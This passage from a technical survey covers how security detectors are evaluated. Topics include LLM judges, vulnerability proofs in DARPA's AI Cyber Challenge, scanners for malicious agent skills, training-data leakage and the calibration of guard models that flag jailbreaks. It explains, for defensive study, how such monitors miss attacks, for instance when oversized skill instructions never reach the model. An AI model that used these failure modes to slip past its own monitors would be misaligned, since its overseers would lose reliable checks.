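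That assumption could easily fail. Suppose 14% of a new scanner's findings are also true, but its explanations are more persuasive and lower the judge's specificity from 0.8 to 0.75. The judge would accept 34% of its findings, and correcting for the old error rates would give 20%, so the new scanner would look better only because the judge missed more of its mistakes.

When a model matches findings against a reference list, false matches can outnumber true ones because most pairs don't match. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two peer-review comments made the same point, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 calibration pairs. Suppose a judge with those rates compared each of 100 findings with each of 64 known vulnerabilities, and 33 of the 6,400 pairs were true matches. It would accept about 29 true matches and 203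 false ones. Many of those pairs would be easier to tell apart than two review comments, but it would still be sensible to compare findings only with vulnerabilities in the same file.

### Running the code

A tester can check many reported software vulnerabilities by running the program. An agent builds an input that should trigger the flaw, then looks for a crash or a report from a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks for errors such as writing outside reserved memory. A working proof of concept is stronger evidence because it shows that the attack works.

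BUGSTONE-E2E reported 2,933 findings in 14 projects, each with written evidence from the code. In a later stage, Wu and colleagues had agents examine 2,125 of them:

| Result | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Runtime evidence, such as a crash or sanitizer report | 644 |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 |
| Plausible from the code, but no runtime evidence | 382 |
| Total examined | 2,125 |

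A detailed written argument was weak evidence on its own, since 52% of the examined findings failed the examination and only about 30%, or 644, had runtime evidence. Of those 644, 224 had a working proof of concept, and 62 met the researchers' strictest standard for an exploitable vulnerability. These totals mostly describe one project, because 459 of the 644 were in the FreeBSD operating system. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, 95 of 195 examined findings had runtime evidence, while none of the 22 in the Java library guava did.

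The remaining 808 findings had not yet been examined. Wu and colleagues rightly keep these separate from the rejected ones, since an untested finding may still be real. Some of the rejected findings may also be real, because language-model agents made those decisions and could have been wrong.

A run is informative only if the tester knows what to look for. Memory errors often crash a program, but the invoice site would keep working normally during a path traversal attack, so the tester would have to place a marked file outside the invoice folder and check whether a request returns it. A crash would also not show a vulnerability if an agent caused it by calling an internal function with a value that no user could supply.

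Even a genuine exploit doesn't confirm the explanation, but a fix based on that explanation can help test it. If the developers of the invoice site followed the detector's advice and restricted the year, the attack through the file name would still work, which would show that the explanation was wrong. BUGSTONE-E2E checks that the attack works before its patch, fails with it, and works again after the patch is removed. All 23 patches passed, but only 11 were for an independent project, and the results come from the agents' own records. The researchers did not rerun the tests.

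### Proofs in the AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help, and judged entries largely by running code. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. A system earned points for a proof of vulnerability if the input it submitted [triggered the flaw through a test program](#) that the organisers had chosen.

 

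*PatchIsland* adds that in challenges based on a code change, the flaw had to appear only after the change. According to lkmidas (2025), a participant, any input that crashed the target counted, as did sanitizer reports.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how the organisers scored each kind of submission:

| Submission | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
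| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Judgement on whether a static-analysis report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking submissions about the same vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score for a challenge by 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. The team Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties, which moved it from second place to third. Correct duplicate proofs carried no accuracy penalty. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability, so the number of proofs is a poor measure of the number of bugs.

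In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it also had its own proof. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, which made it harder for a patch to pass by blocking one input. They also checked patches by hand afterwards.

The contest also included 13 static-analysis reports, eight valid and five invalid. Two teams, including the winner, called a report valid only if they had a matching proof, and gave no answer otherwise. Zhang and colleagues report that three other teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement and submitted both "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The first two teams' caution fits what execution can establish, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that a report is false.

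### Verdicts that a run cannot confirm

One working exploit refutes a verdict that a program is "benign", but no number of failed attacks can confirm it. A tester can report how long the search lasted and which parts of the program it reached, but "benign" still means only that nobody has found a problem.

"Phishing" is difficult for another reason, which is that a page's behaviour may not reveal who runs the site or whether the bank it claims to represent authorised it. Opening a suspicious link in an isolated browser may reveal a login form, but a bank's real website has one too. Similarly, the text of the invoice email in the first section may not reveal whether the supplier sent it. The company that received the email can phone the supplier to check, but nobody will do that for thousands of test emails, so most of the labels will depend on somebody's reading of the text.

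## Why can a detector do worse in use than in its test?

Even with correct labels, a test measures a detector's error rates only on the test's own inputs. In use, the detector receives other inputs, usually with a smaller share of attacks, and its model's training data is less likely to include the answers for them. Published figures for one scanner of agent skills cover both a test and a public hub.

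### One scanner in a test and on a hub

In the test by Yang and colleagues, NVIDIA's skillspector flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of benign skills, depending on the configuration. The researchers also collected its audit reports for 84,560 skills on ClawHub. There it advised against installing 45.8% of skills, or about 38,700. The share that a detector flags is

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

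With the highest FPR in the test (22.2%) and that configuration's recall (94.2%), 33% of ClawHub would have to be malicious for the scanner to flag 45.8% of it. The other configurations would require an even higher share. It's more likely that the scanner's FPR is higher on the hub than in the test. Yang and colleagues left out skills they judged risky or suspicious, and only 53 of their 591 benign skills came from the two wild datasets. The hub may also run a different version or model.

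The number of correct warnings among the 38,700 depends on how common malicious skills are. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other hubs in January 2026. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. If ClawHub had the same prevalence and skillspector caught every malicious skill, its precision would be 0.16/45.8, or 0.35%, which is about one correct warning in 290.

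That figure is only an illustration because the prevalence on ClawHub is unknown. The table shows the best case for skillspector, with perfect recall, under four assumptions.

| Assumed prevalence | Basis | Highest possible precision | Lowest possible FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | the 95 of the 157 skills that Yang and colleagues also judged malicious | 0.2% | 46% |
| 0.16% | all 157 skills | 0.35% | 46% |
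| 4.2% | the 157 plus nearly all unconfirmed candidates | 9% | 43% |
| 20% | a figure from Cisco for ClawHub | 44% | 32% |

The 4.2% is an extreme reading of Liu and colleagues' check of their own method. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. Of those reviewed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained triggers that did not fire within the 60 seconds allowed for a run. The 4.2% counts both groups as malicious, but it still omits any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

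The 20% figure comes from *SKILLLITE* (2026), which cites Cisco for a campaign that planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub. If those skills made up 20% of ClawHub, it held about 4,000 skills at the time. But Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, estimate that ClawHub had 33,399 listings by 20 March 2026, so the campaign's share had probably fallen well below 20% by then.

In all four rows, precision is below 50% and the FPR is higher than any in the test. A warning counts as correct here only if the skill is malicious, which may be too strict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes skillspector's findings as advisory signals that should not block installation alone. *Agent Skills in the Wild* estimated that 26.1% of public skills contain a vulnerability, and if warnings about those also count as correct, precision could be as high as 57%. Either way, a user who sees "do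 not install" on nearly half of all skills will probably start ignoring it.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Weaknesses in the test itself can also make a detector look better than it is. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine common problems, or pitfalls, in their 72 papers on language models and security, with two reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. "At least one" is a low bar, since 62 of the papers failed at least partly to identify their model precisely. Three other pitfalls matter more for deployment:

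| Pitfall | Papers affected | Of these, rated only "likely" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage: the model may have trained on test data | 47 | 27 |
| Truncation: inputs are too long for the model | 24 | 6 |
| Shortcuts: the model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 17 |

"Likely" means that the reviewers had good reason to suspect a problem, for example because the test data was public before the model's training ended, but had no direct evidence of one.

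These problems are older than large language models. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why few intrusion detectors based on machine learning were used on real networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding new attacks, and that normal network traffic is extremely varied. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls and found at least three in each.

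### Test answers in the training data

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by training a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions in three datasets. They then trained further copies with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share leaked, and 20% leakage added 0.08 to 0.11. Memorisation would produce roughly this effect, since a model that scores 0.6 on new functions and nearly 1 on memorised ones would gain about 0.08 from 20% leakage.

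The models in the experiment trained on the leaked functions and their labels for ten rounds, which is a strong form of leakage. A large model that saw the same code once, without labels, would probably gain less from it.

Leakage is easier to rule out when a team trains a classifier from scratch, because the team can search the complete training set for test inputs and near-copies and remove them. Providers of pretrained models often don't disclose their training data, so their users often can't do this. A search for exact copies of the test inputs would also miss answers that appear separately from the inputs, for example in a public advisory about a vulnerability, a blog post about a piece of malware, or a list of known phishing addresses.

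Evertz and colleagues tested for leakage without seeing the models' training data. They gave seven models the first half of 100 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to code changes) and of 100 functions, all from PrimeVul, a public vulnerability dataset. No model completed any of them, even when the researchers accepted a 75% overlap in words. They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, which seems too confident because a model can memorize that a function is vulnerable without being able to reproduce the function. The researchers also found no trace of PrimeVul's projects in the web crawls listed in the GPT-3 paper, but that paper dates from 2020, and the tested models are newer.

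### Do the usual remedies work?

The most common remedy is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, which Evertz and colleagues recommend where possible. If the cutoff date is accurate, the model can't have trained on the test data itself. But the inputs may still not be new in substance, because a phishing page from this week may use a template from two years ago. The test also needs newer data whenever a model with a later cutoff replaces the old one.

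If a test set spans the cutoff, a team can compare results on data from before and after it. A drop afterwards would suggest leakage but wouldn't prove it, because later attacks may be harder. (Evertz and colleagues write that a drop may indicate the absence of leakage, presumably by mistake.)

Another remedy is to test each vulnerable function together with its fixed version. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that includes these pairs and has cleaner labels, fewer duplicates and a split by date. A 7-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 68% on an older dataset but only 3% on PrimeVul. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing in the strictest tests. Evertz and colleagues cite later work that similarly found detectors could not distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones. These results are for older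 models, and current ones may do much better.

Pairs are still a useful test because they expose a detector that only recognises risky-looking code. A detector that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 85% of their fixed versions has good recall, but it can be right about both versions in at most 15% of pairs. If a detector flags each version of a function with the same probability r, in independent runs, it gets both right with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 25%.

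Testing on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions does not prevent leakage, since the fix is usually public and a model may have memorized which version came later. Pairs also give little information about the FPR on ordinary code, because a newly repaired function is an unusual example of safe code.

A private test set avoids leakage through public websites if its inputs and labels were never public. If the detector uses a hosted model, the team has to send the inputs to the provider, so it also has to check that the provider won't train on them. The set also loses its value if the team keeps adjusting the prompt until the score improves. And nobody outside the team can check the labels. For a company choosing a detector, the best option is probably to test on recent inputs from its own traffic and set some aside for a single test after all adjustments.

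### Inputs that don't fit

A detector can also fail because the model never receives the malicious part of an input. Evertz and colleagues measured the vulnerable functions in the same three datasets and found that about half exceed 512 tokens. They report 49.3%, but the percentages in their table average 52.8% and the underlying counts give 50.5%. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection in their review, eight used at least one model that accepts at most 512 tokens. In one real vulnerability, CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the error comes after the first 512 tokens.

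Many current models accept far longer inputs, but the software around them may have its own limit. Yang and colleagues examined 66 cases in which neither the rules nor the language model in Cisco's skill-scanner reported the attack. In 39 of them, the skill's instructions exceeded the scanner's size limit, so the language model never received them. A test with only short skills would not have revealed this problem.

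Blocking every input that the detector can't read in full can also cause false alarms. Some of Skill-scanner's false alarms came from a rule that blocks a skill when the scanner could not inspect enough of it. A test report should therefore give the number of inputs that the detector could not read in full and its verdicts on them.

### Shortcuts and repeated campaigns

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test set but has little to do with whether an input is malicious. For example, 607 of the 703 malicious skills (86.3%) that *MalSkillBench* (2026) takes from public ClawHub repositories ask the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A rule that flagged every skill with an installation step would catch at least 86% of these attacks, but it would also flag many legitimate skills and miss an attacker who changed the instructions. *MalSkillBench* adds generated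 attacks of other kinds for this reason and reports the two sets separately.

Many of the 703 are also copies. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, 193 remained. In the collection by Liu and colleagues, one attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. If a team splits such a collection at random, skills from the same campaign end up in both the training set and the test set, and the detector can score well by recognising the campaign. Holding out entire campaigns gives a better idea of how it will handle a new attacker.

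A team can test for a suspected shortcut by changing only that feature. For example, it could remove the installation step from malicious skills that contain a second attack, and add a harmless installation step to benign skills. If many verdicts change, the detector relies too much on the installation step.

### Attacks and honest inputs change

Attackers change their methods, and honest users adopt new software, so a detector's error rates can drift after deployment. A random split hides this because the training set contains examples from the same months as the test set. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed stricter rules for testing malware classifiers. All training examples must be older than all test examples, malicious and benign examples must come from the same period, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware. The second rule is needed because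 a classifier trained on malware from 2023 and benign software from 2025 can learn to tell the years apart instead of detecting malware.

A detector's inputs can change quickly. According to Xiong and Zhang, the number of agent skills listed on ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175. They also examined whether seven simple features, such as download counts and the presence of scripts, were associated with a skill staying listed. None of the associations passed all their stability tests, and the one for downloads reversed when they looked only at older skills. The study did not use these features to detect malice, but the instability is a reason to avoid building a detector on them. Even if a detector's recall and FPR stayed the same, its precision would fall when a wave of attacks ended, because the base rate of malicious inputs would drop.

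For malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) advises teams to retrain machine-learning detectors every quarter or switch to tools that analyse behaviour. Retraining changes the scores, so teams also need to recalibrate the threshold.

### Detectors that never trained on the task

A team can also use a general language model with only a prompt. Such a detector can't learn the quirks of a labelled training set, because it doesn't have one. It may also lose accuracy more slowly over time. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that the judgement of intent used by IntelGuard, a detector based on a language model, "does not age".

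That claim is hard to test with a pretrained model. If a model's training data ends in 2025, packages from 2021 and 2024 both predate its cutoff, so a steady score over those years doesn't show how the model would handle packages from 2026. A fair time-ordered test has to account for the model's cutoff date and the dates of any examples in the prompt.

A prompted language model can also use shortcuts that it didn't learn from labelled examples in the test set, such as associating credentials with theft. Yang and colleagues analysed 2,790 findings from rules and language models that had led to false alarms, and 36% concerned access to credentials or local data. In one case, detectors blocked a phone-call skill called clawcall because it sent its key to the ClawCall service, which had issued the key.

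The prompt can overfit as well. If a team tries 30 prompts and keeps the one with the best score on 200 examples, part of that score is luck, so the team needs fresh examples to measure the chosen prompt. Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompt and tested it on skills they had not used to find its faults. F1 improved in eight of nine settings, but with Qwen3.6 on an entirely new dataset, it fell from 0.445 to 0.402.

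### What field trials have found

Several research teams have scanned public registries and then checked what their detectors flagged. *MalGuard* (2025) covers 39 days of uploads to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on PyPI with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes four months of monitoring PyPI with its detector, H²GLM. *MalSkills* (2026) covers agent skills from seven registries.

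| Trial | Scanned | Flagged or reported | Confirmed malicious | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 | 144 | 113 | 78% |
| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 | about 166 | about 92 | 55% |
| H²GLM | over 20,000 | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 620 | 400 | 65% |

(The second row is calculated from daily averages.) These detectors had precision above 50%, even though fewer than 0.3% of the scanned items were confirmed as malicious, because they raised very few false alarms. *MalGuard* wrongly flagged about one package in 2,000, and 25 of its 31 false alarms were demos that users uploaded as tests.

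Detectors' findings are confirmed to different standards. PyPI's maintainers confirmed the 19 packages that H²GLM found, while the *MalSkills* researchers reviewed their own 620 results and were still waiting for the platforms to respond. Such reviews can be wrong, as the disagreement over Liu and colleagues' 157 skills shows.

A detector can also raise fewer false alarms in use than its target implies. In a second trial, *One Detector Fits All* monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company with a target FPR of 10%. It raised 1.24 false alarms a day, or about 46 in total, equal to 3% of the packages. The packages a company uses are probably more established than the average upload to PyPI, and may be easier to recognise as safe.

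The table doesn't give recall, because measuring it would require checking what the detectors did not flag. Xiong and Zhang made such a check on a small scale for ClawHub's three scanners. Two annotators reviewed 180 skills, including 100 that no scanner had flagged, without seeing the scanners' output. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that the annotators thought needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills. These estimates apply to a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files were available, so they may not hold for all of ClawHub.

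Audited field results are harder to find for email and for alert triage, where an analyst or an agent decides which security alerts need investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on two sets of alerts, one with 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, and the other with 5 real attacks and 30 false alarms. In practice, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

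On the smaller set, even a perfect score would leave a lot of uncertainty. With 95% confidence, a model that dismissed all 30 false alarms in the test could still escalate up to 9.5% of false alarms in use, or 1,900 out of 20,000 a day. A model that recognised all five attacks could still miss up to 45% of attacks in use. A security team could get better figures by running the agent alongside its analysts for a few weeks and having them investigate a random sample of the alerts the agent would have closed.

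## Can the detector's confidence be believed?

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 95% of the emails it scores at 0.95 should be malicious, and a team can check this by counting how many are. The actual fraction depends on how the detector obtains its scores and on how common attacks are among the emails.

### Three kinds of score

Guard models usually get their score by comparing the probabilities of two answer tokens, such as Yes and No. This score measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other given all the preceding text, so it can depend on the form of the question. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked general-purpose language models to answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to let it through. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, swapping the two letters changed whether the model mainly raised false alarms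 or mainly missed harmful texts.

A model can also write a probability, such as "90%", as part of its answer. That number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) notes that it may reflect the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats a probability stated before the reasoning as an estimate of the chance that the model can solve the problem, and one stated afterwards as an estimate of the chance that this answer is right.

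The share of repeated runs that flag an input estimates r(x), so it measures the detector's consistency. With five runs, this share can take only six values.

Hu compared stated probabilities, token probabilities and agreement between five repeated answers on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the texts were harmful. For all six models, stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, but token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. Agreement between repeated answers ranked them less well. The best score therefore depends on whether a team needs calibrated probabilities or an accurate ranking of verdicts.

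### When the reasoning settles the verdict

If a detector answers in one sampled token, the token probability and the long-run share of flags are nearly the same. They can differ greatly if the detector reasons first. For example, the detector flags the earlier C function in 28% of runs, and the result depends mostly on one word early in its reasoning. If the rest of the reasoning leads firmly to one conclusion, the final token score will be near 1 in 28% of runs and near 0 in the others, so no single run will give a score of 0.28.

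In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one safe prompt, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text. Reasoning made it more accurate overall but cut its recall at a 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. Many of the wrong scores were as extreme as the right ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removed most of the real detections.

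The effect was different for stated probabilities. The table gives the average recall of another model, QwQ-32B, at a 1% FPR.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated probability | 10.0% | 15.5% |

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also argues that reasoning improves stated confidence. Reasoning did improve it in Chegini and colleagues' test, but the stated scores were still less useful than token scores obtained without reasoning.

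Repeated runs may not restore the lost information. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model with 3 billion parameters that reasons before each verdict. Its token score was at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and two independent runs gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts. The share of runs that flag a text would therefore be close to 0 or 1 for most texts, including many that the guard gets wrong. The guard's F1 of about 79% on text responses means it makes roughly 54 errors for every 100 harmful responses it catches. The study tested only one reasoning guard and proposes a competing guard that doesn't reason.

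### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if, among all inputs with score p, a share p is malicious. Few inputs have exactly the same score, so testers group them into ranges. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 emails, of which 160 are malicious:

| Score range | Emails | Mean score | Malicious | Share malicious | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.04 | 21 | 3% | 1 |
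| 0.2 to 0.4 | 120 | 0.30 | 30 | 25% | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 44 | 55% | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 39 | 65% | 5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 26 | 65% | 30 |

A reliability diagram plots each group's share of malicious emails against its mean score. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here, the top group's point is far below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each group:

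ECE = 0.70 × 1 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 30 = 3.2 points

The ECE can be low even when the scores are badly wrong for the emails that the detector blocks. Suppose it blocks every email that scores above 0.8. Going by the scores, about 2 of the 40 blocked emails should be legitimate, but 14 are. This has little effect on the ECE because the blocked emails are only 4% of the total. A detector that flags 1% of its inputs could have an ECE of only 1% even if every alert is false. A test report should therefore separately give the gap between scores and actual outcomes above the blocking threshold, along with the number of inputs used to calculate it.

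Many studies hide this problem further by measuring confidence in whichever verdict the detector gives. A score of 0.04 then counts as 96% confidence in "safe". In the example, this would group the 40 blocked emails with the 700 that the detector confidently allowed. Those 740 verdicts are 95.3% correct with a mean confidence of 95.9%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 0.6.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

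Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

Here pᵢ is the score of input i, and yᵢ is 1 if the input is malicious and 0 if it isn't. A lower Brier score is better. If each email had its group's mean score, the detector's Brier score would be 0.090.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalises a detector that can't tell inputs apart. A detector that gave all 1,000 emails a score of 0.16 would be useless but have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.16 × 0.84, or 0.134. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) uses such a constant prediction as the baseline for a skill score. In this example, the skill score is 1 − 0.090/0.134, or 0.33. The baseline is important when attacks are rare, because even a useless detector can then have a very low Brier score. At 1% prevalence, always answering 0.01 gives a Brier score of 0.0099.

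### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They measured each model's confidence in its verdict and considered an expected calibration error above 10% poor. The lowest average errors were still above that, at 14.4% for judging users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging chatbots' responses (MD-Judge). On a test set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

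Calibration was especially poor on jailbreak prompts, where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are right and the F1 is for harmful prompts, as is usual, most of the calibration error came from correct verdicts with low confidence. That F1 would mean at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. In that case, a team that blocked only prompts with scores above 0.9 would let through many jailbreaks that WildGuard recognises at a threshold of 0.5.

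A score can also be misleading because it partly reflects the prompt, not just the response it is meant to rate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one.

Newer guards are not clearly better than these older models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 existing guards and their own LLaDA-Guard on seven datasets. The table gives the results for six of them.

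| Guard | Average ECE | Range across datasets | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% | 0.104 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 2.5% to 29.5% | 0.108 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% to 27.1% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% | 0.113 |

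Llama Guard 4 was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3. Lek and colleagues emphasise their guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 is less than one point. Calibration varies much more between datasets than between guards, so a guard's average ECE on public benchmarks is a poor predictor of its calibration on a company's own traffic.

The most recent general-purpose models may be better calibrated, at least on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy on logical proofs. At the highest confidence level, the gap was 0.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. These results may not carry over to detecting malice, because questions about malice often lack the definite answers that proofs have.

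### Recalibrating the scores

A team can correct miscalibrated scores without retraining the model. The usual methods need labelled inputs that are in neither the training set nor the final test set. Two of these methods work with the log-odds of a score, ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.99.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

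The team tries different values of T and keeps the one that gives the lowest average log loss on the labelled inputs. The log loss of one input is −ln(p) if it is malicious and −ln(1 − p) if it is benign, so a benign email with a score of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, while one with a score of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.9. In Hu's test, the best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With T = 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. This method needs the least data because it fits only one number, and Hu used about 700 texts.

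Platt scaling adds a second number:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The team fits a and b by logistic regression, which also minimises the log loss. The constant b can correct a detector whose scores are all too high or too low. Temperature scaling can't do this because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. The team needs a reasonable number of both malicious and benign inputs to fit b reliably.

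Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The team sorts the inputs by score and labels each malicious input 1 and each benign one 0. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, the team replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging groups this way until the values never fall. For example, the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This method can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it needs much more data because each step may depend on only a few labels. If the 20 highest-scoring inputs are all malicious, the method assigns them a probability of 1, even though up to 14% of such inputs could be benign, at 95% confidence.

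The source of the labelled data matters as much as the method. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, which reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others. Average ECE fell by at most 3.3 points, and for MD-Judge it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The studies also used different models, so the data source may not explain all of the difference, but a team should still label a sample of its own traffic if it can.

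Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It gives the guard a blank input, divides the probability of each answer by its probability on the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 2 called a blank prompt safe with 98.9% probability. If it then gave a real prompt a 10% probability of being unsafe, the corrected probability would be

(0.10 / 0.011) / (0.10 / 0.011 + 0.90 / 0.989) = 91%

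Such a large correction can reverse verdicts. The correction lowered average ECE by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards tested on prompts, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on two sets of harmful prompts and rose sharply on several mixed sets. This pattern would be expected if WildGuard now called nearly everything unsafe.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector's scores better at separating reliable verdicts from unreliable ones. In *Beyond Confidence*, a 2026 study of code models, isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of one vulnerability detector's scores from 12.9% to 2.2%, but a measure of this separation stayed near 0.754. *ObliVul* (2026) describes a newer vulnerability detector whose raw scores already roughly matched the observed share of vulnerable functions, so temperature scaling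 made only minor corrections.

Scores can also be badly calibrated but still rank verdicts usefully. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right, then tested them on datasets left out of training. The best-calibrated model had an average ECE of 20.6%, but it gave a correct verdict a higher score than an incorrect one about 78% of the time.

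### A score of 0.9 when attacks are rare

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose a team calibrates a detector on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. Among the emails that score 0.9, nine are phishing for every legitimate one. If only 1% of the emails the detector receives after deployment are phishing, legitimate emails are 99 times as common as phishing ones, so nine emails with the same score will be phishing for every 99 that are legitimate. The probability that an email with that score is phishing is then 9/108, or 8.3%.

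Bayes' theorem gives the general correction. With odds defined as p / (1 − p),

odds in use = odds in test × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds in test)

| Score on balanced data | At 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | At 0.1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

This correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds, about 4.6 at 1% prevalence. Platt scaling can make the same correction through b, but temperature scaling can't, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever T is. Hu's test uses balanced benchmarks, so even its temperature-scaled scores would be far too high for ordinary traffic. LLaDA-Guard's conversion to probabilities also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

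The correction assumes that only the proportions of malicious and legitimate emails differ between the test and actual use. If legitimate emails in use look more suspicious than those in the test, an email that scores 0.9 will have less than an 8.3% chance of being malicious. The team also needs to estimate the prevalence, which is often uncertain, as it was for malicious skills on ClawHub.

### Using calibrated scores

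A team needs only a good ranking to decide which alerts an analyst should read first. Neither the prevalence correction nor temperature scaling changes the ranking. Calibration becomes useful when the team has to combine alerts from several detectors, since a 0.7 from one should then mean the same as a 0.7 from another.

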